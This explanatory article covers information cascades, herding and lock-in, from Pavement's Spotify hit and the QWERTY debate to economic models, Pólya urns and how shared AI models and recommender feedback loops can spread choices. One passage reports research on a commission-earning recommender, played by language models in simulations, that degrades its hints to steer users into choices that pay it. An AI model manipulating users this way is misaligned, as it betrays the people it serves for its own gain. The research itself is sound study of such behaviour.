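# How Recommender Systems and AI Models Turn Arbitrary Early Choices into Mass Outcomes

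## What an information cascade is and how rankings and AI models can spread one

In an information cascade, each person's choice no longer depends on their own private information, because what they see others do outweighs it. Economists developed the idea in the early 1990s to explain why crowds of sensible people quickly settle on one option, sometimes a poor one. People now constantly see one another's choices in download counts, charts and search rankings, and hundreds of millions also ask a small number of AI models their questions. Any of these can turn an early or accidental choice into nearly everyone's choice. Researchers have studied whether the same option would win if events started over, and whether a worse option can keep its lead.

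### A hit with only one history

The rock band Pavement recorded "Harness Your Hopes" for a 1997 album but left it off. The song came out on a minor CD in 1999, and few people outside the band's following knew it. In 2017 it jumped to the top of Pavement's Spotify page. Nate Rogers (2020), in Stereogum's *Why Is The Obscure B-Side “Harness Your Hopes” Pavement’s Top Song*, used archived copies of the page to date the jump. He suggested it happened because Spotify had turned on Autoplay by default that January. Autoplay keeps playing similar-sounding songs when a listener's own selection ends.

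Pavement's "Harness Your Hopes" went gold in the United States on 16 May 2024, the equivalent of 500,000 sales, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gen X parents, Gen Z kids rejoice* (2024). A month later, American Songwriter's *How Pavement's "Harness Your Hopes" Unexpectedly Became Their First Gold Record* reported that the song had more than 150 million Spotify plays, compared with 42 million for "Cut Your Hair", the band's only American chart hit.

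The evidence that Spotify's Autoplay feature started the Pavement song's rise is decent but indirect. A Spotify employee traced the sudden success of a song by another band, Galaxie 500, to the same feature in the same month, but for Pavement the link is based on timing. Even if Autoplay did start the rise, the success may not be an accident, because the song may simply be good. Stephen Malkmus, Pavement's singer, told Stereogum that an edit to the tape had put him off the song and that leaving it off the album was his mistake. Damon Krukowski of Galaxie 500 raised the possibility that Autoplay favours whichever song in a band's catalogue most resembles other bands' songs. If so, a song could succeed for a systematic reason that has little to do with how much listeners like it.

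A single history is not enough to tell which of these accounts is right. A researcher would need to rerun the years after 2017 many times, with and without Autoplay, and know which Pavement songs people pick without being steered. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) points out that only one run of history can be observed. Polling today's fans would not help much, since many of them discovered the band through this song.

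Even in a well-studied case, it can be hard to tell whether an early accident decided the outcome. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY keyboard won largely because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the experiments said to show a rival keyboard was better were dubious, and that typewriter makers competed too hard to have kept a bad layout. In *Path Dependence*, a survey of the dispute, Puffert concludes that the explanation of the early history depends largely on how much typing instruction the manufacturers themselves gave, which neither side had established.

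### Cascades, herds and lock-in

Suppose a diner has heard good things about the restaurant on the left, but she sees eight people in the one on the right and nobody on the left, so she goes right. If she would have gone right whatever she had heard, she is in an information cascade. Later diners then can't infer from her choice what she had heard, so her information is lost to them.

A herd is a state in which everyone from some point on makes the same choice, whatever the reason. Commuters who all open umbrellas in the rain form a herd but not a cascade, because each of them can feel the rain. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two terms and warns that economists use "herding" in several senses, including to mean a cascade. Cumulative advantage is any process in which being ahead makes further success more likely.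 It includes cascades, but also cases such as a shop giving more shelf space to whatever sold last month, where customers need not infer anything from what others bought.

All of these can produce path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of early events, so a rerun could end differently. In the simplest model that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, everyone adopts a product if two people with favourable private information choose before two with unfavourable information, and everyone rejects it if the same four people choose in the reverse order.

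To judge whether a cascade's result is bad, experimenters compare it with each option's appeal, which is its share of choices when people choose without seeing what others chose. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) defines quality in much the same way and adds that the better option in this sense need not have more intrinsic merit. Appeal depends on the group of people choosing, but it is still the right comparison for asking whether influence led them to choices they would not have made alone.

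Lock-in here means a lasting majority for the option with less appeal. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) uses the word only in this sense, although other writers use it for any stable majority. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, applied it to an economy that chance events have committed to one technology, whether or not that technology is efficient. The opposite of lock-in is self-correction, in which popularity moves back towards appeal as more people choose. Which one happens depends on the influence curve, the probability that the next person picks an option as a function of its current share of past choices. A lead can last only where that probability is at least as high as the share.

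A process can be unpredictable without ever locking in. If the less appealing of two options ends with 20% of choices in some reruns and 40% in others, earlier choices affect the split, but the more appealing option still wins every time.

An arbitrary winner is an option that would not reliably come out on top again if the process were rerun, or that people choosing independently would not have put first. Either condition is enough. If Krukowski's suspicion is right, "Harness Your Hopes" might win every rerun with Autoplay on, but it would still be an arbitrary winner if listeners choosing on their own prefer "Cut Your Hair".

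### Recommender systems, language models and AI agents

A recommender system is software that selects and orders options for each user, usually after training on users' past behavior. The Council of the European Union's text of the Digital Services Act applies the term more broadly, to any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information or set its order and prominence, including in search results.

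A language model learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes text in reply to requests. Developers adjust it further, for example by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer. They can turn it into an AI agent by connecting it to tools, such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

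### Four channels for one choice

Visible counts are the most familiar way a cascade spreads. A shopper sees that 4,000 people bought one kettle and 30 bought another, and takes this as a reason to buy the first. Likes, follower totals, election polls and citation counts work the same way.

A ranked list can influence choices even when it shows no popularity counts. People look at the top of a list first and often stop there, so options near the top get extra attention because of their position alone. This is called the position effect. When a site sorts by popularity, past choices determine the order, and the order influences later choices, even those of people who don't care what is popular. Many sites both show counts and sort by them, so a researcher who wants to separate the two effects has to vary the order while holding the counts fixed, or hide the counts.

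Retraining can spread a cascade more slowly. A recommender system learns from users' responses, and users can respond only to what it shows them. Suppose a system has shown Song X 1,000 times and recorded 100 plays, and has shown Song Y 10 times and recorded 2 plays. Listeners played Y at twice the rate, 20% against 10%, but a system that ranks by total plays will still show X more, collect more plays of X, and train on those. This cycle, in which a system's outputs shape the behaviour it is next trained on, is called a feedback loop. Something similar can happen with language models because, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers often gather users' feedback after release and update their models in response.

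When many people consult the same AI model, their choices can converge without anyone observing anyone else. Suppose ten thousand people each ask the same chatbot to name a new café, and it gives most of them the same name. None of them has seen a count, a chart or another owner's sign, but their advice has the same source. The name is the model's default, the answer it gives when the user leaves the choice to it. Whatever accident produced that default happened during training, before any of the owners asked.

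People often confuse sharing an AI model with copying one another, because both look from outside like a crowd doing the same thing. When people copy their predecessors, the first few choosers have outsized influence, and a different order can produce a different winner. The order doesn't matter if everyone consults the same model, because the ten-thousandth café owner gets the same advice as the first. A rerun with that model will therefore tend to produce the same winner, even if the winner is no better than the alternatives. To find out whether the choice was arbitrary, a researcher has to change the model or retrain it. A developer can move all of a shared model's users at once by updating it, whereas a crowd of copiers shifts when one of them receives new information and acts on it.

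Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a public announcement that is slightly more accurate than each person's private information. Everyone follows the announcement, starting with the first person to choose, and no one needs to see what others chose. A large population therefore acts on one piece of evidence, and on average chooses worse than it would have without the announcement. An AI model's advice could have the same effect, at least where users cannot tell how little its accuracy exceeds their own.

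In practice the channels combine, as they did for Pavement's song "Harness Your Hopes." Autoplay was a common source, because one piece of software queued songs for listeners who could not see each other. Once the song had built up plays, Pavement's page showed it first, with its play count, to anyone who looked up the band.

### Measuring unpredictability and inequality

Salganik and colleagues ran the same music market several times, each with a separate group of people, and compared these "parallel worlds" using two measures. Both are based on a song's market share, which is its downloads divided by all downloads in its world.

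Unpredictability concerns the differences between worlds. For song i, take the absolute difference in its share between two worlds, and average over every pair of worlds:

uᵢ = average of |mᵢ,ⱼ − mᵢ,ₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

U is the average of uᵢ over all the songs. The Gini coefficient, an older measure of inequality, concerns a single world. With S songs it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S · Σₖ mₖ)

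where i, j and k here run over songs. It is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when one song among very many takes everything.

| | World 1 | World 2 | Difference between worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Song B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.2 | 0.1 | |

Each song's share differs by 0.3 between the worlds, so U is 0.3. In World 1 the gap between the songs is 0.4. The double sum counts this gap once in each direction, which gives 0.8, and dividing by 2 × 2 × 1 gives 0.2. In World 2 the gap is 0.2, and the same steps give 0.1.

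A high U does not prove that the winner changes between worlds. U would also be 0.3 if Song A's share were 0.9 in one world and 0.6 in the other, and Song A would win both times. Both measures depend on the number of songs, S. U cannot exceed 2/S, which is 1 for two songs but only about 0.04 for 48, and the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 0.5 for two songs. Worlds also differ somewhat by chance, even when nobody influences anybody. Salganik and colleagues estimated this chance difference by randomly splitting the people who chose independently into two halves 1,000 times and averaging the differences. Neither measure accounts for a song's appeal or how long its lead lasts, so neither can establish lock-in. Song B's win in World 2 counts as lock-in only if people choosing independently prefer Song A and Song B's lead lasts.

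### What each kind of evidence can settle

| Kind of evidence | What researchers can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial markets | Whether separate groups with the same options end up with different winners, and how far these depart from appeal | Whether leads last, and how much marketing, critics and friends add |
| Longer laboratory runs | Whether a head start for the weaker option survives many more choices | What happens where popularity itself makes an option more useful, as with keyboards |
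| Simulations of recommender systems | How retraining plays out over many cycles, and which design choices drive it | Whether real users behave like the simulated ones |
| Experiments on live platforms | How far a count or a position moves real users | How the whole platform would look after a different history |
| Populations of AI agents | Whether agents that see each other's choices converge, over many reruns | Whether people would do the same |
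| Measurements of models' answers | How often a model repeats itself, and how far different models agree | Whether users adopt the answers |
| Studies of people who use models | Whether users of the same model produce more similar work | Whether the similarity lasts or spreads beyond the task |

Results from AI agents need extra caution because the agents can agree both by seeing each other's choices and by running on the same model. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), researchers rebuilt the music market of Salganik and colleagues with language-model agents. They kept its sequential choices and parallel worlds, but the agents recommended newly generated songs instead of downloading existing ones, and made a fixed number of selections, whereas the human listeners chose how many songs to sample. For each model, the researchers compared 16 worlds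 with social information against one world without it. That comparison can isolate the effect of seeing others' choices. However, the songs' appeal in the world without social information reflects the leanings of the one model all the agents run on, whatever personas the researchers assign to them.

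## Theory: how sensible people herd into the wrong choice

In 1992 economists published two independently developed models in which a crowd can settle on the worse option even though nobody is careless or wants to conform. In both models, people choose one after another. Each person has some private evidence about which option is better and sees what everyone before them chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. The models assume that one option is better for everybody, which is a stronger assumption than one option having more appeal, the quality that experimenters measure.

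Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows beforehand that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private signal that points to A or B. Any signal may be wrong, and all are equally reliable. Suppose 99 signals point to B, but the one person whose signal points to A arrives first. She goes to A. The second diner infers her signal, sees that it cancels his own, and chooses A because of the 51% chance. He would have gone there whatever his signal, so the third diner learns nothing from him and faces the same decision. All 100 people eat at A, although their signals together make it practically certain that B is better.

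If the second diner had followed his own hint, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after. He made the best choice for himself, but it left the people behind him worse off. Banerjee calls this effect a herd externality.

### The two-option model, person by person

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, start with a choice to adopt or reject something. For example, farmers might decide in turn whether to plant a new seed that is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each farmer has a private signal that is right with probability p, which is greater than a half, and the farmers' errors are independent. A farmer whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

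Ann chooses first and follows her signal. Bob sees her choice and infers her signal. If his own signal agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin.

If Ann and Bob chose differently, Carol, the third farmer, knows that their signals conflicted, because Bob would have matched Ann if his signal had agreed with hers. Carol therefore follows her own signal, and the process starts again with her in Ann's position. If Ann and Bob both planted the seed, Carol knows that Ann's signal was favourable and that Bob's probably was. An unfavourable signal of her own cannot outweigh that, so she plants whatever her signal is, and a cascade begins. Dan, the fourth farmer, knows that Carol would have planted anyway, so he learns nothing from her choice and plants too, as does everyone after him. Two rejections start a cascade against the seed in the same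 way.

A farmer therefore needs to know only how many more people have planted than rejected. A cascade starts as soon as either side leads by two. The table shows two queues of farmers with the same six signals in different orders.

| Farmer | Signal in queue 1 | Choice in queue 1 | Signal in queue 2 | Choice in queue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Favourable | Plants | Unfavourable | Rejects |
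| 2 | Favourable | Plants | Unfavourable | Rejects |
| 3 | Unfavourable | Plants | Favourable | Rejects |
| 4 | Unfavourable | Plants | Favourable | Rejects |
| 5 | Favourable | Plants | Favourable | Rejects |
| 6 | Favourable | Plants | Favourable | Rejects |

Even when the signals come in a fixed order, the outcome can go either way. If Ann's signal is favourable and Bob's is not, Bob's coin toss determines whether a cascade in favour of the seed starts at once.

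### How often the crowd is right

Suppose the seed really is better. Ann and Bob both plant it if both have favourable signals, or if only Ann does and Bob's coin comes up for planting. The probability of this is p² + p(1 − p)/2, or p(p + 1)/2. They choose differently with probability p(1 − p), and then the process starts again. The probability that the cascade is eventually the right one is the first number divided by the chance that a pair settles the matter:

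P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

At p = 0.6, a pair starts the right cascade with probability 0.48, the wrong one with probability 0.28, and neither with probability 0.24. When a cascade does start, it is therefore the right one with probability 0.48/0.76, or about 0.63. After ten people, fewer than one queue in 1,000 still has no cascade.

If the farmers could see one another's signals as well as their choices, a farmer who followed the majority of 101 signals would be right about 98% of the time at p = 0.6, and accuracy would approach 100% as the queue grew. When only choices are visible, the millionth farmer is right 63% of the time, barely better than Ann's 60%. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate in their later review that farmers who see only choices always achieve less than half of the possible improvement over deciding alone.

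These numbers depend on the assumption that a person whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin. The 2021 version of the review assumes instead that this person follows their own signal. Bob's choice then always reveals his signal, and the probability of a correct cascade rises to p² / [p² + (1 − p)²].

| Accuracy of one signal (p) | Correct cascade, ties settled by coin | Correct cascade, ties settled by own signal |
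|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Banerjee's main model has infinitely many options, of which only one has a payoff. Each person receives a signal with probability α. The signal is correct with probability β and otherwise points to a random option. People without a signal copy a predecessor who seems to have had one. The probability that nobody ever finds the right option is (1 − α)(1 − β) / [1 − α(1 − β)], which is one third when α and β are both one half. If the same people chose without watching each other, about a quarter of them would find the right option every time. Watching others still helps on average, because nearly everybody ends up at the right option in the other two thirds of cases, but it also makes total failure possible.

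### Why cascades break easily

Even if ten thousand farmers have planted the seed, their choices provide no more evidence than Ann's and Bob's alone. At p = 0.6, that evidence gives a 63% chance that the seed is better. Suppose a research station announces an unfavourable test result that is only as reliable as one farmer's signal. The chance falls to 53%. A farmer whose own signal is also unfavourable puts it at 43% and rejects the seed, while one with a favourable signal plants it. Choices depend on private signals again, so the cascade is over. A new cascade can then form, either for planting the seed or for rejecting it.

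Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasised this fragility in 1992 because other explanations of conformity imply the reverse. If people conform to avoid punishment, or because a product is more useful when others have it, a larger majority is harder to dislodge.

Because cascades are fragile, new public information can end a wrong one. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that, at p = 0.75, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81 if no public information arrives. An average of one public signal per 1,000 people raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98. Fragility also produces fads. In another of their examples, people know that the better option may have changed after the first 100 choices. The chance of a change is 5%, but behaviour reverses more than 9% of the time because people have so little confidence in the old cascade.

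Cascades are harder to identify in real cases. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a New Mexico village where the share of growers using a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later after villagers decided it tasted worse. They suggest that a wrong cascade may have reversed, but the growers had eaten the corn, so ordinary experience explains the fall just as well. Their figures on tonsil removal fit the model better. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others three times that rate, and investigators could link the differences only to medical opinion. However, doctors who trained together could produce the same pattern without a cascade. Organ transplants match the model's queue more closely. Zhang's 2010 research, which the review cites, found that patients turn down good kidneys because earlier patients on the list refused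 them.

### How better information can leave a crowd worse off

Suppose Ann's signal is right 61% of the time and everyone else's is right 60% of the time. When Bob's signal disagrees with Ann's choice, he now follows her instead of flipping a coin. Carol knows that Bob would copy Ann whatever his own signal was, so she learns nothing from his choice, and the whole queue ends up relying on Ann's signal alone. Later farmers are then right 61% of the time, down from 63% when all the signals were equally good. If Ann's signal were right only 59% of the time, Bob would act on his own signal, the people behind him would learn from his choice, and later farmers would be right about 66% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues call a person in Ann's position a fashion leader.

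A slightly more accurate public announcement harms a crowd for the same reason. If it is right 61% of the time, Ann and Bob gain a little from it, but Carol and everyone after her lose.

A public signal too weak to start a cascade can also do harm. Bikhchandani and colleagues construct a case in which people have three possible private signals, strong, middling and poor, and a public announcement is right only 51% of the time. Without the announcement, the first person adopts on a middling signal. After an unfavourable announcement, the first person rejects on a middling signal, so the second person can't tell from the rejection whether that signal was middling or poor. The second person's expected profit falls by about a quarter, from 0.0425 to 0.0311.

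The theory suggests that health authorities may do harm by publicising sketchy findings early, but should publish strong ones. Once a cascade is under way, any public information helps, because people are copying earlier choices and their own choices no longer reveal anything new.

Some institutions already limit what early choosers reveal to later ones. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some courts, such as those of the US Navy, still do. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest not telling a doctor who gives a second opinion what the first one was. Banerjee proves that in his model, if the first several people cannot see each other's choices but everyone after them can see earlier choices, nearly everyone in a large enough population finds the right option.

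### When cascades do not form

A farmer who can only plant or reject reveals little about how sure she is. If she could choose any acreage, and the best acreage rose steadily with her confidence, her choice would reveal her exact belief. Later farmers could then recover all the signals and would eventually learn the truth. Banerjee makes the same point about a model in which people guess a number and larger errors are penalized more. Cascades return when the range of choices is limited. If the field has a maximum acreage, everyone who is confident enough plants all of it, so their choices no longer reveal their individual signals. Most choices on a platform, such as whether to download a song, are closer to the yes-or-no case.

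Cascades also fail to form if private signals can be arbitrarily strong, because someone will eventually hold evidence that outweighs the earlier choices, however lopsided they are. The general result comes from *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000). As the review states it, when there are two possible states of the world, people eventually learn the truth if and only if signals are unbounded in this sense. If signals are bounded but finely graded, a crowd can herd on the wrong option without ever being in a cascade. Each person could still have chosen differently given a strong enough private signal, but from some point on nobody does.

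Even when signals are unbounded, strong ones can be so rare that the expected wait for a lasting correct herd is infinite. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that no data could distinguish extremely rare strong signals from none at all. Gathering evidence also has a cost. In the two-option model, Bob would not pay even a small price for a signal, since he can do just as well by following Ann. Nobody behind him pays either, so everyone's choice depends on Ann's signal. Such a cost stops learning even when signals are unbounded or choices are continuous.

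People's tastes may also differ. Smith and Sørensen show that each taste group can then form its own herd, or that learning can stall without any herd. In the second case, which they call confounded learning, people choose the options in the same proportions whichever one is better. New choices then give no information about which is better, and people keep splitting between the options forever.

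Prices can prevent cascades too. In a competitive stock market, informed buying raises the price, which removes the reason to copy the buyers. Free downloads and fixed-price products lack this price adjustment. Banerjee adds that extra rewards for being first, as with patents, discourage herding but do not eliminate it unless they are very large.

People can herd into the wrong choice even when they see how earlier choices turned out. In an example from the review, option A pays either 1 or −1, and option B pays either 2 or −2. Once someone has tried A and earned 1, everyone may keep choosing A and never find out that B would have paid 2.

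Download counts raise a different problem because they show how many people took a product but not how many looked and declined. The review describes a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see such a count but do not know how many others decided before them. In this model, a cascade against the product cannot start, but a cascade in its favour is almost certain in a large population, even if the product is the worse choice.

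The herd externality persists under most of these changes. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that people who act in their own interest reveal too little information to those who choose after them, so groups learn slowly and come to behave alike. Learning stops completely only when people choose among a few coarse options and their private signals are limited in strength, or when evidence takes money or effort to gather.

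### When people misjudge each other

In these models, everyone reasons perfectly about everyone else, but real people rarely do. Some mistakes help the group. For example, an overconfident farmer who acts on her own signal when she should copy others gives the farmers after her information that copying would have hidden. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a 2010 analysis by Weizsäcker of many laboratory experiments, in which people followed their own information more often than was in their interest.

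Other mistakes are dangerous, such as treating each earlier choice as independent evidence when most people were copying. In a model by Bohren (2016), only some people see what others chose, and they may badly underestimate how many of those others were copying. They then treat a growing crowd as growing evidence and can become certain of the wrong answer. The herd is no longer fragile, and it becomes harder to break as it grows. Whether a little new information can break a real herd therefore depends on whether its members realise how little evidence it rests on.

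### When an AI supplies the public signal

Some platforms label news stories with an AI's estimate of whether they are true. A reader then judges a story from the label, her own impression, and other readers' judgments, which the label has already influenced. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a label to the two-option model. Since everyone sees the same label, it counts only once, as a head start for one side. If the AI is at least as accurate as a single reader, every reader follows it, as with the public announcement. If it is less accurate, early readers still act on their own impressions, so they can overturn a wrong label but sometimes overturn a right one.

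A small improvement in an AI's accuracy can make the crowd much less accurate if it makes the AI more reliable than readers' own impressions. If each reader's impression is right 70% of the time, an AI that is right 69% of the time leaves late readers right about 80% of the time. An AI that is right 71% of the time leaves them right only 71% of the time, and it would need about 80% accuracy to make up the loss.

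On average, real readers do not behave this way. Lu and colleagues fitted a version of the model to data from an earlier experiment, in which people judged news stories with help from an AI that was more accurate than they were. The average person gave the AI less weight than their own impression, but as much weight as the judgments of three to six other people. Most participants would never have followed the AI based on its judgment alone, while a minority trusted it enough to cascade at once. In simulations, relying too much on a weak AI did more harm than relying too little on a strong one. Giving different readers different AI signals kept their judgments more informative.

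An AI may also control how much each person learns privately. In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) model a recommender that cannot lie and knows no more than its users, but sets the accuracy of the hint each user receives. Suppose earlier choices put the chance that a restaurant is good at 65%, and the recommender's hints are normally right 70% of the time. A diner who gets an unfavorable hint stays away. If the recommender earns a commission from the restaurant, it can lower the accuracy to 60%. An unfavorable hint then no longer outweighs the crowd's choices, so every diner goes in. Arghal and colleagues prove that a biased recommender will lower the accuracy of its hints in this way over some ranges of public belief. A recommender that aims to help users instead makes its hints more accurate when the benefit justifies the cost. In simulations where language models played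 both the recommender and the users, the recommender's strategies broadly matched the theory. Some departures suggest that the models do not update their beliefs strictly by the rules of probability.

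## Theory: when an early lead becomes permanent

A cascade breaks easily because it is based on one or two people's information. An early lead can be much harder to undo if each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. Mathematicians study this cumulative advantage with a simple game of chance.

### The Pólya urn

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after George Pólya.

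The first draw is as good as a coin toss. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues also have a chance of 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The pattern continues for longer runs. Any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability

k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

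whatever the order of the colours, and there are n! / [k! (n − k)!] such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), so every number of reds from 0 to n is equally likely.

The share of red balls eventually settles, because each new ball changes it less. One more ball can move the share by about eight percentage points when the urn holds 10 balls, but by at most a hundredth of a point when it holds 10,000. The share can settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, with every value equally likely, so one run of the urn might end at 7% red and the next at 93%. On average, the final red shares in two runs differ by about 33 percentage points, so U, the measure of unpredictability, is 1/3.

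### Arthur's competing technologies

Red and blue balls are equally good, so the urn cannot show a worse option winning. Arthur's 1989 article on competing technologies covers that case for technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them. In Puffert's description of the framework, small events that Arthur treats as random shift early market shares, and positive feedback magnifies the differences. Puffert's example is railway gauge, the width of the track. A gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the lines it connects to use it.

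To illustrate such a model with invented numbers, suppose mountain railways prefer narrow gauge and lowland railways prefer broad gauge. Each company gets 1 point for every earlier company that built the gauge it chooses, plus 5 points if that gauge is the one it prefers. It builds the gauge that offers more points, or its preferred gauge if they tie. The two types of company are equally common and build in random order.

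At first, every company builds its favourite, so narrow track's lead goes up or down by one at random. Once narrow track is six ahead, lowland companies also get more points from it than from broad track. Every company then builds narrow track, so its lead can only grow. Broad track wins in the same way if it gets six ahead. One of the two is certain to win, and this takes 36 companies on average.

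Now suppose each earlier broad line is worth 2 points, while each narrow line is still worth 1. There is a 1 in 64 chance that the first six companies are all mountain railways. If they are, even a lowland company building seventh gets 6 points from narrow track and only 5 from broad, so it builds narrow track, as does every company after it. The 50th company gets 49 points from the earlier lines, but it could have had 98 if those lines had been broad.

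Each company made the best choice available to it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a forerunner of the 1989 article, found that the overall result can be inefficient even when every choice is rational, and that ordinary policy measures cannot always shift market shares once they are locked in. In the second railway example, a subsidy of 2 points would persuade the seventh company, if it were a lowland railway, to build broad track. After 50 narrow lines, the subsidy would have to exceed 45 points. Foresight can make lock-in worse, because companies that expect narrow track to win have a reason to choose it before it has much of a lead.

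### The influence curve

A track gauge becomes more useful as more railways use it, but a song does not become more useful when strangers download it. Whether a song's early lead lasts depends on the influence curve f(x), the probability that the next person picks an option whose share of past choices is x. Gelastopoulos and colleagues trace the idea back to Herbert Simon, who used such curves to study how predictable elections are when voters see the polls.

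Suppose eight of the first ten people chose an option, and the next person picks it with probability 0.6. Its expected share falls from 80% to 8.6/11, or about 78%. After n choices, the expected change in the share is

[f(x) − x] / (n + 1)

On a graph of f(x) against x, the share tends to rise where the curve is above the diagonal line y = x, fall where it is below, and stay the same where the two meet. The Pólya urn's influence curve is the diagonal, so its share has no tendency to rise or fall.

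In an example from van de Rijt, only 15% of people would choose option A over option B on their own, but by accident 95% of the early choosers picked A. If the probability that later people choose A is halfway between 15% and A's share so far, they choose it 55% of the time at first. After as many people have chosen at that rate as chose early, A's overall share is down to 75%, and the next people choose it only 45% of the time. Van de Rijt concludes that B comes to dominate. Under the halfway rule, A's share moves toward 15%, the only share that equals the probability of choosing A.

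The correction is slow, because each new choice counts for less as the total grows. If 19 of the first 20 people chose A, its expected share falls below half after about 105 people and is still 20% after about 5,000. An experiment that stops early can therefore end with a worse option ahead, even though that option would have lost its lead if the experiment had continued.

### When lock-in is possible

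Suppose A is the less appealing option, meaning that people pick it no more than half the time when both options are equally popular. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that lock-in is possible if and only if A's influence curve enters the region

y > x > 0.5

An early lead for A can become permanent only if, at some majority for A, the next person chooses A with a probability larger than that majority. Otherwise, any majority for A tends to shrink. If such a majority exists, the probability must drop below A's share again before that share reaches 100%, because some people always choose B. A's share tends to grow just below the point where the two cross and shrink just above it, so the share can settle there after a lucky early run of choices for A.

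The theorem assumes that the probability of the next person choosing A depends only on A's current share and never falls as that share rises. People may differ in their tastes and in how much they follow others, because the curve relating share to probability is an average over everyone. Early choosers may also behave differently, as long as later ones follow a stable curve.

A standard formula for choice under social influence, the logistic curve, shows how the strength of influence matters:

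f(x) = 1 / [1 + ((1 + d)/(1 − d)) · exp(b(1 − 2x))]

Here d is the difference in appeal, measured as the gap between the two options' chances of being chosen when they are equally popular, and b is how strongly popularity affects people's choices. If d is 0.2, people choose A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time when the two are equally popular.

| A's share so far | Chance the next person picks A, b = 2 | Chance the next person picks A, b = 4 |
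|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 60% | 77% |
| 80% | 69% | 88% |
| 90% | 77% | 94% |
| 98% | 82% | 97% |

With b = 2, the chance of choosing A is below A's share in every row, so any majority for A shrinks. A ends with about 13% of choices, well below the 40% it would get if the options were level. So social influence still has a large effect, but it widens the better option's lead.

With b = 4, the chance of choosing A is higher than A's share when that share is 70%, 80% or 90%. If A's share passes about 60%, it tends to grow to about 96%. Otherwise it tends to fall to about 1%. Gelastopoulos and colleagues put the threshold for lock-in at b = 3 for this difference in appeal. With a smooth curve like this one, lock-in requires strong influence, and the winner ends up with nearly all the choices.

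### The marginal majority effect

Lock-in can also happen with weaker influence, if people respond more to which option is ahead than to the size of its lead. Gelastopoulos and colleagues define the marginal majority effect, M, as the jump in an option's probability of being chosen when its share moves from just below 50% to just above it.

Suppose M is 0.2 and the difference in appeal, d, is 0.1. When the options are exactly level, A's probability is 0.45. Half of the jump lies on each side of that value, so A's probability is 0.35 when it is narrowly behind and 0.55 when it is narrowly ahead. If A has 51% of past choices, the next person picks it 55% of the time, and its lead grows. In general, A's probability when it is narrowly ahead is

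(1 − d + M) / 2

This is more than one half if M > d. The curve then enters the lock-in region immediately to the right of 0.5, so M > d is enough to make lock-in possible. It is not necessary, because the smooth curve with b = 4 allows lock-in without a jump.

Because M and d cannot add up to more than 1, lock-in is possible for any pair of options when M > 0.5. The first version of the railway example comes close to the largest possible jump. Among 1,000 railways, when a gauge's share rises from 49% to 51%, it goes from 20 lines behind to 20 lines ahead, and the share of new companies that build it goes from 0% to 100%.

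Gelastopoulos and colleagues also prove a minimum for the probability that A ends with a lasting majority when M is greater than d:

P(lock-in) ≥ 2(M − d)(1 − d) / [(1 − d)(1 − d + M) + 2M]

For M = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the less appealing option wins in at least 13% of reruns. The true probability can be much higher, because the formula gives a lower bound that holds for every curve with those two values.

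Lock-in of this kind can be hard to notice. If A's probability stays at 0.55 however large its lead, its share settles at 55%, whereas the steep logistic curve produces a near-monopoly. A smaller accident can also start this lock-in, because A needs only to get past 50%, compared with about 60% for the curve with b = 4.

The condition M > d is easier to check than the full theorem because researchers need to measure people's choices only when the two options are nearly level. It also fits the results of three experiments well. The paper, by Gelastopoulos and colleagues, first circulated in 2024 and appeared in *Science Advances* in February 2026.

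A bare majority might sway people for several reasons. Someone who is unsure may follow whichever option is ahead. A news report may name the leading candidate without giving the margin. Gelastopoulos and colleagues add that an online algorithm can create the jump by emphasising popularity ranks when it displays options.

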